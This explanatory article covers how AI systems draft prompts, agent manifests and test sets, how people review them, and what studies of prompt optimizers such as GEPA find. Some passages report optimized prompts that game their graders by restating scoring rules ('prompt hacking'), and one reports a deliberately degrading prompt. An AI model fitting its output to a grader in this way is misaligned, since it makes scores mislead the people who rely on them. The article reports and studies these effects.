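# AI-written prompts, agent manifests and evaluation datasets, and the shift from writing to human review

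## What are these artifacts, and what does it mean to review one instead of writing it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The same model can translate a letter, answer a customer or write software. What it does depends largely on the *prompt*, the text that states its task and the requirements for its output. A business that builds a service on a model usually keeps one standing prompt, called the system prompt, which the model receives before every customer's message.

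An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. The model requests an action, such as looking up an order or editing a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. People keep much of the standing background an agent needs in an *agent manifest*, a file the agent loads when it starts work. This file is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and some researchers call it a context file. A *skill* is a folder of instructions for one class of tasks, headed by SKILL.md, which the agent loads only when it needs it. Skills could consist of program code, but Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, found that they rely mostly on static instructions, so checking a skill also means reading prose.

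Prompts, manifests and skills steer a model. An *evaluation dataset* is used to measure a model and consists of test items, each with an answer key or a grading rule. *Artifact* here means any of these four. Until recently people wrote artifacts by hand, but now language models draft them and people review the drafts.

"Manifest" has older uses in software. A package manifest, such as the package.json file of a JavaScript project, lists the libraries a program needs. A deployment manifest sets out how a program runs on its servers, including the number of copies and the amount of memory. A program reads both kinds by fixed rules, and a misspelt library name soon produces an error. By contrast, the website for AGENTS.md, an agent manifest format, lists no required fields and allows any headings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes CLAUDE.md in its documentation as "context,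 not enforced configuration", and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. A mistake in an agent manifest therefore triggers no error message, so somebody has to notice that the agent is behaving differently.

### A refund agent drafted from one paragraph

Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. She gives a language model this paragraph:

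> We sell kitchenware. People can send things back within 30 days for a full refund. Sale items are final. If something arrives broken we always put it right. I want to see anything over £200 myself. Be friendly, but don't let people take advantage.

The model returns a system prompt, a manifest and a test set of 200 items. The system prompt includes these lines:

```
You handle refund requests for a kitchenware shop. Be warm and brief.
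Refund any item in full if the customer asks within 30 days of purchase.
Sale items are final. Never refund them.
If an item arrives damaged, offer a refund or a replacement.
Pass refunds over £200 to the owner.
```

The manifest lists what the agent can do and under what rules:

```
Tools
- look_up_order: items, prices, dates, delivery status
- issue_refund: pays the customer at once; cannot be undone
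- message_owner: sends the owner a note
Rules
- Look up the order before issuing a refund.
- Any single refund of £200 or less needs no approval.
- For damage claims, ask for a photograph first.
```

And three of the 200 test items look like this:

| Item | Customer's request | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Unused saucepan, full price, bought 12 days ago | Refund in full |
| 87 | Casserole dish from the sale, arrived cracked | Refuse: sale items are final |
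| 131 | Unopened knife, bought 33 days ago, delivered 26 days ago | Refuse: more than 30 days since purchase |

All of it reads well, so the owner could quickly approve everything, including several things she never decided. Her paragraph doesn't specify whether the 30 days run from purchase or from delivery, or what happens when a sale item arrives broken, though "always" is a fairly strong hint about the second.

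The damage a mistake does depends on which artifact contains it. A mistake in the prompt affects every answer it applies to, so each customer whose parcel took a week has 23 days to return it, and nobody told the owner. A mistake in the manifest affects every session. The wording "Any single refund of £200 or less" lets the agent refund £150 twice on one £300 order without asking the owner, and issue_refund cannot be undone.

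Item 87 can harm customers only indirectly, by changing what the owner believes about her agent. Suppose ten of the 200 items share its flaw. An agent that compensates those ten customers, as she would want, can score at most 95%, while an agent that turns them all away can score 100%, so she picks the second. The item lacks *validity*. A valid item is correct and answerable, and it tests what it is meant to test. Item 87 may also have high *difficulty*, which here means how often the models under test fail it, not how hard it looks to a person. A good model fails item 87 because the answer key is wrong, so a high failure rate alone cannot distinguish a hard item from a broken one.

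Another problem is specific to having one model draft everything. The purchase-date reading is in both the prompt and the key to item 131 because both came from the same guess at the same paragraph, so the test set will count the prompt's mistake as correct. Even a *paired evaluation*, in which the owner runs the same requests with and without an artifact and compares the results, would count the mistake as a success if she scores both runs with that key.

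### What agent manifests contain

Researchers have learned about real manifests almost entirely from coding agents, which write and change software, because their manifests are stored in public repositories (project folders, with their full history, on sites such as GitHub). A refund agent's manifest would have different contents but the same format and many of the same weaknesses.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025) collected CLAUDE.md files created between February and June 2025. It kept only projects with at least 20 later commits (saved changes), which left 253 files from 242 repositories. Two inspectors labelled each file by the kinds of instruction it contained, and a third helped settle disagreements. The successor study, *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories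 and included OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot as well as Anthropic's Claude Code. Its figures on content come from a hand-labelled sample of 332 files.

| Kind of instruction | First study: % of 253 files | Successor: % of 332 files |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the program | 77.1 | 63.0 |
| Implementation details, such as code style | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Architecture | 64.8 | 68.1 |
| Testing | 60.5 | 75.9 |
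| System overview | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Development process | 37.2 | 65.1 |
| The agent's role and conduct | 15.4 | 24.1 |
| Performance | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Security | 8.7 | 14.8 |

The columns do not show a trend, because the second sample mixes three agents and uses a revised set of labels. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the two inspectors in the successor study disagreed on 438 of 2,227 assignments. But the figures are of the same order of magnitude in both samples. Most files cover how to build, test and structure the code, and few mention security. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues note that developers may handle security elsewhere, in code review or with scanning tools, so the lack of a security section does not always mean they neglected it.

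The files vary in size. The successor study describes one of 21 lines and another of 329 lines with 74 sections, and the median lengths were 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and 335.5 for Codex. They also tend to grow, since a typical commit to a Claude Code manifest added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for all three agents. Even one added line may affect the code an agent writes. In one repository, 60.82% of the eligible lines in the agent's commits broke a four-space indentation rule before the rule entered the manifest, and 11.03% did afterwards, although the researchers caution that their two case studies cannot establish cause.

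Because manifests grow by small additions, a person reviewing a 57-word change may miss an older instruction that it contradicts, three screens up or in another file. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) give the example of Dawarich, a location-tracking application. Its AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while its CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Of the 386 pairs of corresponding sections they compared by hand, 16.1% gave divergent guidance, though some of the differences may be intentional. A manifest can also become outdated when the code changes and the manifest doesn't. Treude and Baltes call this *context rot*, and *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites their finding of stale references in 23.0% of 356 repositories.

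### How machine drafting became routine

In Claude Code, the /init command drafts a manifest. According to Anthropic's *Using CLAUDE.md files*, the agent examines the project's package files, existing documentation, configuration and code structure, then generates a CLAUDE.md. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* documents a command of the same name that generates an AGENTS.md. According to the AGENTS.md site, more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, and most coding agents will produce a first version on request. One draft can steer several companies' products. Copilot's coding agent, for example, has read AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Google's GEMINI.md since August 2025 (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025).

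Models write some steering text without anyone asking for a draft. Claude Code's auto memory, for example, consists of notes that the model writes for itself from a user's corrections and loads at the start of later sessions. A user can go a long time without reading them. Similarly, a *prompt optimizer* is a program that has a language model propose prompts, scores them on examples and keeps the best.

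It is hard to say how many manifests are machine-written. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them. When each repository's files were treated as one set, 15.8% of the sets matched the signature of an /init command. Among sets with a usable history, 33.1% had an /init signature, text that other tools insert, passages shared between projects, or a first commit that carries an AI agent's mark. This figure can both miss machine writing and overstate it. Claude's /init leaves a recognizable opening line, but the Codex command leaves only a set of headings, and a developer who pastes in a chatbot's draft leaves no trace. A trace may also concern only one paragraph in a file that a person otherwise wrote.

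Anthropic's support pages recommend reviewing the draft once after /init to clean it up, then skimming the file every quarter for stale lines. Zarzycki found later edits in 82.4% of the file sets with a generator's signature and 81.7% of the rest. But 36.4% of all sets had at least one later edit marked as an AI agent's, so an edit is weak evidence that a person read the file. A tidy draft isn't necessarily useful either. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) summarizes one experiment that found no improvement from auto-generated files and only marginal gains from human-written ones.

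### Authoring and review

*Authoring* means deciding what a text must say and writing it, while *review* means starting from an existing text and judging it. The two overlap in practice, because authors reread their own work and a reviewer who rewrites half a draft has authored that half.

Reviewing instructions is often quicker than writing them. The median instruction set in Zarzycki's census has 818 words, which takes three or four minutes to read. Writing that many words of accurate instructions takes far longer, and most of that time goes into research and decisions rather than typing.

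A reviewer can approve a text without making the decisions that writing it would have required. If the shop's owner had written the 30-day rule herself, she would have had to decide when the 30 days start. The draft says "within 30 days of purchase", which is grammatical, common in the trade and close to what she had in mind, so nothing on the page leads her to consider the question. Omissions are even harder to notice. The draft doesn't mention customers who paid with a gift card, and reading it line by line won't reveal that. To notice the gap, she needs her own list of what the text should cover, and drawing up that list is a large part of authoring.

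Shanto and colleagues tested a related task, writing manifests for coding agents, with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Explicit guidance from a template of standard topics raised the model's coverage of those topics from 18.7% to 82.8%, so the drafts looked nearly complete. The researchers then compared, by hand, 278 sections from the developers' own files with drafts the model wrote with similar files to consult. The model fully kept the developers' intent in 19.4% of the sections, partly kept it in 61.2% and left out the other 19.4%. In the partial cases, a draft could keep a section's general purpose but lose individual requirements or conditions. A current model would probably lose less, and the developers' files may not be purely human work either, given Zarzycki's traces. But when a section has the right heading, a quick reader can easily overlook a missing condition, as with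 the owner's cracked casserole dish.

A reviewer also has less information than an author. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of the directives in manifests give no reason. The person who wrote a rule presumably knew the reason for it and could tell when it stopped applying. A reviewer who sees only the rule can check that it is clear and possible to follow, but has to guess whether it is right.

Writing rules by hand isn't reliable either, because people forget things, and a draft can supply what they forgot. The photograph rule in the refund agent's manifest appears nowhere in the owner's paragraph, and she may well be glad of it. The risk is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, which a fluent draft makes more likely. Suppose 20 of her 200 test items have flaws and she finds and repairs 12. Eight remain, a *residual error rate* of 4%, and she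 has no direct way to see that number. She might get help from an *AI critic*, a language model that looks for errors in an artifact before or alongside a human reviewer. Claude Code has one for manifests in its /doctor prompt-audit command, which reports contradictions between files and references to files or commands that do not exist, and changes nothing until the user asks. Such a check could flag the clash between "never refund" sale items and the promise to put damage right, but it could not determine which of the two the owner meant.

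Only she can settle that, and a drafting tool can ask her. Claude Code has an optional version of /init that explores the project, asks the user follow-up questions and shows a proposal before it writes any files. If the shop's model had worked that way, it might have asked whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery. She could have answered in five seconds, and the rule would have been her own decision even though the model wrote it.

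## How does an AI system write a prompt, and does it write better ones than people do?

The simplest way to get a machine-written prompt is to ask for one, as the owner of the kitchenware shop did. She could also paste an existing prompt into a chat with a few examples of what went wrong and ask for a rewrite. Programs can send the same request automatically. *TextResNet* (2026), a paper on how to tune systems that chain several model calls, includes one such request. It contains the current prompt, the role of the component that uses it and a batch of failure reports. The model has to look for patterns across the batch and return a complete new prompt that is "self-contained, clear, and stricter than the original".

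That exchange doesn't show that the new prompt is better. A stricter rule may fix the three failures the model was shown and break ten cases that used to work. To find out, someone has to run both prompts on the same examples and compare how many each gets right. A prompt optimizer automates both the rewriting and the comparison, searching for the prompt with the highest score.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem for systems with several prompts. For a single prompt *p* it comes to

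$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu\big(\Phi(x;p),\,m\big)\big]\quad\text{with at most } B \text{ rollouts}$$

Here *x* is an input, such as a customer's request, and *m* is what the grader needs to judge the output, such as an answer key. Φ(*x*; *p*) is the system's output when it runs with prompt *p*, and μ gives that output a score between 0 and 1. The expectation averages the score over 𝒯, the tasks the system will receive. A *rollout* is one run of the system plus its scoring, and *B* limits the number of rollouts because each one costs money. An optimizer can't compute the average over all future tasks, so it uses the average over a sample of examples.

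The owner's wishes can affect the result only through *m* and μ. Suppose she ran an optimizer on her 200 test items, and the key for item 87 was wrongly marked "no refund" for a sale dish that arrived cracked. A prompt that added "even if damaged" to the sale rule would gain a point, so the optimizer would tend to keep it. Her wish for a friendly tone would have no effect, because the keys record only whether to refund.

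### Generate and select

The Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) of 2022 is an early method of this kind and one of the simplest. As Chen (2026) describes it in *Simplicity Goes Far*, APE shows a language model a few example inputs with their correct outputs and asks for an instruction that would produce those outputs. It collects many candidate instructions, scores each on other examples and keeps the best. For the refund agent, the model might see ten requests with the right decisions and propose twenty versions of the rules.

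The model that writes the candidate prompts receives no feedback on their scores. It writes each one from a new sample of examples, so the search depends on generating enough varied candidates and scoring them accurately. APE also had an optional stage that generated variations on the best candidates, but the gains levelled off within a few rounds, and the stage was off by default.

### GEPA: rewriting from failures

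GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, adds a model that reads the failures. It works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into a feedback set, which the rewriting model may read, and a selection set, which supplies only scores.
2. Score the starting prompt on every item in the selection set. This prompt is the first member of a pool.
3. Pick a parent prompt from the pool.
4. Run the parent on a small batch from the feedback set and record the model's reasoning, its tool calls and its outputs.
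5. Score each output and attach an explanation in words, such as a compiler's error message or a human grader's comment.
6. Give a language model the parent prompt, the records, the scores and the explanations. It works out which instructions led to the failures and writes a new version.
7. Run the new version on the same batch. If the score has not improved, discard it. Otherwise add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
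8. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out, then deliver the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

When a system has several prompts, GEPA changes one at a time, in rotation.

Much of the method's appeal comes from step 5. The rewriting model can learn only that something failed from a score of 0, but with an explanation such as "refused a refund although the parcel arrived 26 days ago", it can work out which rule to look at. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people who already grade a system's answers can write these explanations too.

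Step 3 is less obvious. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these scores on a selection set of four items:

| Prompt | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

For each item, GEPA lists every prompt that reaches the top score: A and C on items 1 and 2, A on item 3, and B on item 4. It then drops any prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other scores at least as well on every item and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA drops C, even though C's average is twice B's. It keeps B because B solved the one item that A failed, whereas an optimizer that always builds on the best average would keep only A. GEPA then picks the next parent at random, in proportion to the number of items on which each remaining prompt has the top score, so A has a 75%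 chance of being picked and B has a 25% chance.

B would make a poor final prompt, but it may contain a rule that A lacks, and a rewrite of B can build on that rule. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's selection rule with two alternatives on four tasks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA's rule raised the mean score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always building on the prompt with the best average and 5.11 for keeping the four prompts with the best averages.

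The finished prompts are readable and often long. One began as a single-line instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA expanded it into instructions that explain why a second search is necessary and what it should look for. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A reviewer can agree or disagree with that advice, which nobody can do with a change to a model's weights.

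### How large the gains are

Agrawal and colleagues first compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which, unlike GEPA, changes the model's weights. They used GRPO, which has a model attempt each task several times and adjusts the weights towards the better attempts. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, the average score was 45.23 with the starting prompts, 48.91 with GRPO and 54.85 with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. However, GRPO scored higher on the AIME-2025 mathematics competition, with 38 to GEPA's 32.

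The GEPA paper also compares GEPA with MIPROv2, an optimizer that proposes instructions and worked examples and uses a statistical model to decide which combinations to try. On GPT-4.1 mini, the starting prompts averaged 53.03, MIPROv2's prompts 58.67 and GEPA's 65.22. But GEPA started from simple prompts, such as the one-line search instruction, so these scores are little guide to how its prompts would compare with one that a person had worked on for a week.

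Chen ran a plain generate-and-select search, modelled on APE, on the same six tasks to find out how much, if any, of GEPA's gain depends on reading failures.

| Task, with GPT-4.1-mini | Starting prompt | Generate and select | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 36.10 | 59.00 | 65.00 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 40.33 | 54.67 | 49.67 |
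| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 48.13 | 51.53 | 49.83 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.81 | 94.09 | 90.10 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 59.52 | 64.21 |
| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 |

The averages are the same, and the plain search used 55% fewer rollouts at 32% lower cost. But GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math and worse on three other tasks. On HoVer, the plain search needed about as many rollouts as GEPA, after a smaller run scored only 45.67. Chen thinks it may help to read failures when an error can arise at any of several steps, but his comparison does not isolate that cause. The scores come from single runs, so a two-point gap could be due to chance.

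Agrawal and colleagues, who developed GEPA, report that it uses most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts on the selection set. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes variants that fully score 20 candidates instead of GEPA's 30. These variants led on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

Anyone approving an optimized prompt should distrust the score that comes with it, because an optimizer that tries many prompts on a few items and keeps the top scorer will favour prompts that happened to suit those items. On IFBench, Chen's selected prompt for GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.7% on the selection items and 51.5% on the test items. On LiveBench-Math, a larger search budget raised the selection score and lowered the test score. The shop's owner would need to set aside some requests before the search begins and judge the resulting prompt only on those.

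Gains may also shrink as models improve. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested four kinds of optimizer on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Most of the tests used qwen3.8-flash. They compared each optimized prompt with its starting prompt on the same day, because the service's scores drifted by 0.028 between days. On a financial analysis task, GEPA changed the score by 0.0024, less than the ±0.007 variation between repeated runs of one unchanged prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GEPA accepted none of its own rewrites in 28 rounds. The model solved all 60 AIME problems, so GEPA had nothing to improve there.

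Yang and Li attribute the pattern to the fact that a better prompt can correct a misread instruction or a wrong output format, but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks or make room for an answer when the output limit is too low. When they capped answers at 150 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, every method they tried scored near the bottom of the scale. Some searches also made the prompt worse. On the financial task, a search that began from preset rules about the model's strengths and weaknesses ended near 0.13 in three of five runs, compared with 0.67 for the prompt it was meant to improve.

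Most of these comparisons rest on 20 test items, and there is an awkward exception with gpt-6, where GEPA raised the financial score from 0.70 to 0.84 (0.89 in one passage of the paper). Part of the new prompt restated the grader's scoring rules, which the rewriting model had inferred from failure reports. Without that part the score fell by 0.035, so Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of the gain to fitting the prompt to the grader and the rest to clearer instructions. They discarded several other gpt-6 results because the service had switched to a different model during outages.

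Another reasoning model also improved in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026). GEPA raised the DeepSeek model's exact-match score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%, a statistically significant change. The new prompt instructed the model to give only the final boxed answer and to write exact values instead of decimals, so some of the improvement came from answers that had been right, or nearly right, but in the wrong form. This fits Yang and Li's explanation better than their own main result does.

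The quality of the starting prompt matters at least as much as the model. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) planted a faulty rounding rule in an agent's prompts and ran GEPA on them. Accuracy rose by 14.4 points because GEPA removed the rule. When GEPA started from the same prompts without the rule, accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of fault, with four GEPA runs from each starting point, but it shows that a weak starting prompt can make an optimizer look good.

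### Machine-written against hand-written

Comparisons with prompts that people wrote give mixed results, and most of the human prompts were short.

In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026), plain hand-designed prompts did as well as optimized ones. The study tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 items from each of six datasets. The hand-designed prompts averaged 74.5%, and the optimized ones averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on how many examples the optimizer received. However, the optimizer ran for only three rounds, and GPT-4o-mini both revised the prompts and did the tasks. A stronger model might have improved the prompts more.

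The clearest evidence in favor of AI-written prompts comes from Nubank, a financial company with over 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent and a set of *evaluators*, which are language models that grade the agent's conversations. The team ran GEPA on the evaluators' prompts. With a brief manual prompt, the evaluator that checks the agent's use of card-delivery data agreed with human experts in 58.07% of cases. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 56.62%, so the manual prompt was almost useless. After GEPA, agreement rose to 73.01%. Two other evaluators improved by about three and four points.

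A fourth evaluator's improvement is less dramatic than it looks, because its test set had only 27 conversations, 30% of the 90 that were labelled. The manual prompt scored 68.88%, below the 77.78% that giving the same answer every time would earn, and the optimized prompt scored 88.89%. The optimized prompt therefore got 24 conversations right, three more than the constant answer would.

People did much of the work behind these gains. Three analysts labelled every conversation and wrote out their reasons, and GEPA's rewriting model took those reasons as input. The comparison shows that GEPA can turn experts' case-by-case explanations into general instructions, which is useful if the experts find it easier to judge cases than to write rules. It doesn't show whether GEPA would beat a specialist with the same material and an afternoon to write a prompt, because the brief manual prompt was only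 a starting point.

Gupta and colleagues had domain experts, rather than an AI system, revise the support agent's own prompts section by section and test each change. When the team moved the agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before replying, because GPT-5 followed the instructions more literally and they didn't require the lookup. Adding one directive solved the problem.

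On reasoning models, it is harder to tell whether AI-written prompts do better than hand-written ones. Yang and Li tested a hand-written prompt with qwen3.8-flash, and it scored within 0.002 of the uncompiled starting prompt on all three tasks. On MATH-500, manual prompt engineering raised the DeepSeek model's score by 2.0 points, which could be chance, while GEPA raised it by 5.6. The direct comparison favoured GEPA only weakly, with a p-value of 0.047 before any correction for multiple comparisons.

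An optimizer can beat a hasty human prompt when it has a few hundred well-labelled examples and there are errors of format or interpretation to remove. Whether it can beat a careful author who has studied the same examples remains open. Neither case applies to a small shop owner who has one paragraph describing what she wants and no labelled examples. She must choose between her own draft and the model's, and a good score on test items written by the same model would not show which is better.

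### Requirements outside the score

A prompt usually contains several requirements, and an optimizer may score only one of them. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested what happens to the others. They fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs so that they could not choose the most striking analysis afterwards.

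Their main task was HotpotQA. The starting prompt asked the model to answer questions from supplied paragraphs and made four further demands:

- Reply with one JSON object (a structured format that programs can read) and nothing else.
- Cite the titles of the paragraphs that support the answer.
- Write "UNANSWERABLE" if the paragraphs do not contain the answer.
- Keep the answer to 20 words.

GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad each rewrote this prompt in three separate runs. TextGrad is an optimizer that uses a model's criticisms of the outputs to revise the prompt. All three received only one score, the share of answers that exactly matched the key. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the task and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the rewrites.

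Han and Kim then compared the old and new prompts item by item, using fixed program checks and no human or AI judges. For each requirement they calculated a net regression rate:

$$\text{net regression}=\frac{\text{new violations}-\text{repairs}}{\text{all test items}}$$

A new violation is an item that met the requirement under the old prompt and fails it under the new one, and a repair is the reverse. Exact matches rose by 21 to 34 points, while citations got worse by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Answer length and the handling of unanswerable questions also seemed to get worse. By the criterion set in advance, all three optimizers had reduced compliance with requirements that the score didn't include.

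They then noticed that violations of different requirements rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a common cause. They traced the pattern to their own checking program, which counted a reply as breaking every content requirement if it could find no JSON object in it. Such replies accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. The optimized prompts had led the model to write out its reasoning before giving its JSON, and the experiment's 200-token limit could cut off the reply before the JSON appeared. All 1,629 unreadable replies in the study's question-answering tasks were exactly 200 tokens long.

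Han and Kim ran the same HotpotQA prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| HotpotQA, % or percentage points | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **200-token limit** | | | | |
| Exact match | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| No readable answer | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| Net regression in citations | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| **1,024-token limit** | | | | |
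| Exact match | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| No readable answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Net regression in citations | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

With more room, the damage to citations disappeared, and scores on the other two content requirements stayed within half a point of where they had been. MIPROv2 went from the weakest optimizer to the strongest. Han and Kim therefore withdrew their first, broader reading, that the optimizers had made the model cite worse or guess more often. The optimizers had found prompts that made the model more accurate by making it think aloud, despite an instruction to output only JSON.

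That can still break a product, because software that expects pure JSON would reject any reply that opens with reasoning. At the higher limit, between 25.7% and 62.2% of replies opened that way, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt. However, over 90% of replies under the starting prompt failed the strict format check, mostly because the model wrapped the JSON in code markers that a program can easily strip off.

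A reviewer would probably not have noticed the change by reading the optimized prompts, because the key phrase of each requirement was still there in 61 of 63 cases. Han and Kim searched only for these phrases, so they could have missed wording elsewhere that weakened a requirement, but a reviewer with a checklist would have marked nearly every requirement as present. The fault appeared in the outputs, but a reviewer had to check more than the accuracy score to see it.

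Two simple safeguards did not solve the problem. The first rejected any optimized prompt that made an unscored requirement worse on balance. On HotpotQA it rejected every candidate, so the accuracy gain was lost too. The second gave a reply a score of zero during the search if it broke any requirement. With GEPA, this raised the share of strictly valid JSON from 19.2% to 73.7% but lowered exact match by six points. With MIPROv2, the search returned the starting prompt. Han and Kim meant both safeguards as reference points and do not rule out that better-designed methods would work.

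The evidence is narrow because it comes from one model family and small search budgets, and the substantial effects appeared on only one of three tasks. On SQuAD 2.0, another question-answering set, the optimized prompts handled unanswerable questions slightly better than before. Han and Kim also did the truncation analysis after seeing the data. Even so, their advice is easy to follow. They recommend reporting how many replies are cut off or unreadable alongside the accuracy score, and looking for a common cause before treating each count of violations as a separate fault.

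### Length, gaming and upkeep

People also have to be able to maintain a prompt. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) measured what they call prompt hygiene. They found that TextGrad's prompts grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length, and that 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetition. On one task, TextGrad's final prompt had 4,002 characters and their own optimizer's had 350, and the model passed every check with either prompt. Chen found a similar gap between GEPA's prompts, which ran from about 5,300 to 12,100 characters, and those from plain search, which ran from about 1,300 to 3,000.

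PrefPO, the optimizer that Singhal and colleagues propose, does not need labelled answers. One model compares the outputs of two prompts against plain-language criteria, without seeing the prompts, then picks the better output and explains why. Another model uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. On difficult instruction-following tasks, PrefPO scored 82.4%, slightly below TextGrad's 84.5%.

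Singhal and colleagues also looked for *prompt hacking*, where a prompt exploits the criteria instead of meeting their purpose. The restated scoring rules in Yang and Li's gpt-6 prompt are an example. They report it in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's, but GPT-4.1 made those judgements, and the team was comparing its own method with a rival. Both people and models rated the prompts for readability and ease of maintenance, though Singhal and colleagues call the human evaluation preliminary. The measurements of length and repetition are more reliable because a program can count both. Even the lower rate of prompt hacking is high enough to justify checking for it.

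Adding text to a prompt can help or harm, depending on what is added. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined almost 20,000 before-and-after pairs from optimizer runs. In their main analysis of 2,095 pairs, they tested 60 links between a kind of edit and a kind of task, and two remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both involved tasks that the model must carry out in sequence. On these tasks, edits that added redundant or irrelevant material were associated with a loss of about six points, and edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of about six. GPT-4o rated the edits, and optimizers often change several things at once, so the edits may not have caused these changes.

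An experiment in *GEPA* demonstrates this more directly. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that the optimizer looked for prompts that made the model perform worse, and forbade it to contradict the task or remove anything needed to solve it. It produced an ordinary instruction mixed with trivia, such as that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer. A reviewer would have found the trivia odd and might well have deleted it, but would hardly have predicted a 66-point drop.

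Prompts that an AI system rewrites during daily use can accumulate clutter that nobody intended. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) describes a system that extracts concepts and skills from school curriculum documents, one chapter at a time. Whenever a chapter's output failed a check, an agent rewrote the prompt, and at first the system saved each rewrite to a shared library for later chapters to use. A fix for one chapter therefore became an instruction for the whole subject. For example, "Egyptian fractions" ended up in the general mathematics prompt.

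At the 77th run, the team stopped saving the rewrites. They deleted the versions for individual grades and cut the mathematics prompt by hand from 1,544 words to 356. The agent still rewrites a prompt after a failure, but the new version is now used only for that run. After these changes, 91.5% of runs finished without a person's help, compared with 67.6% over the whole period. The shorter prompt may not explain any of the difference, because the team changed the models, the checks and the number of attempts at the same time. They also kept one of the agent's early rewrites and used it as the starting prompt for every science chapter they report.

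## Do agent manifests written by AI help the agents that read them?

A prompt optimizer scores its candidates before it delivers one, but the commands that generate agent manifests only have the agent explore the project and write the file, without scoring it. Researchers run paired evaluations to find out whether the file is useful.

### How agents write and load a manifest

When a developer runs /init, the agent drafts the manifest following its maker's instructions. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues note in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) that the instructions in Codex and Qwen Code (Alibaba's coding agent) call for an overview of the code. Claude Code's instructions call only for the broad structure and discourage listing parts that an agent could easily find.

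The software around the model then adds the manifest to the model's input in every session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested versions of Claude Code that automatically read the CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder, and any CLAUDE.md in a subfolder once the agent worked there. They did not read AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md contained a line importing it. With skills, the agent first sees each skill's name and a one-line description, then opens the full text if the description seems to fit the task. Unlike a manifest, a skill's full text therefore doesn't take up space in every session.

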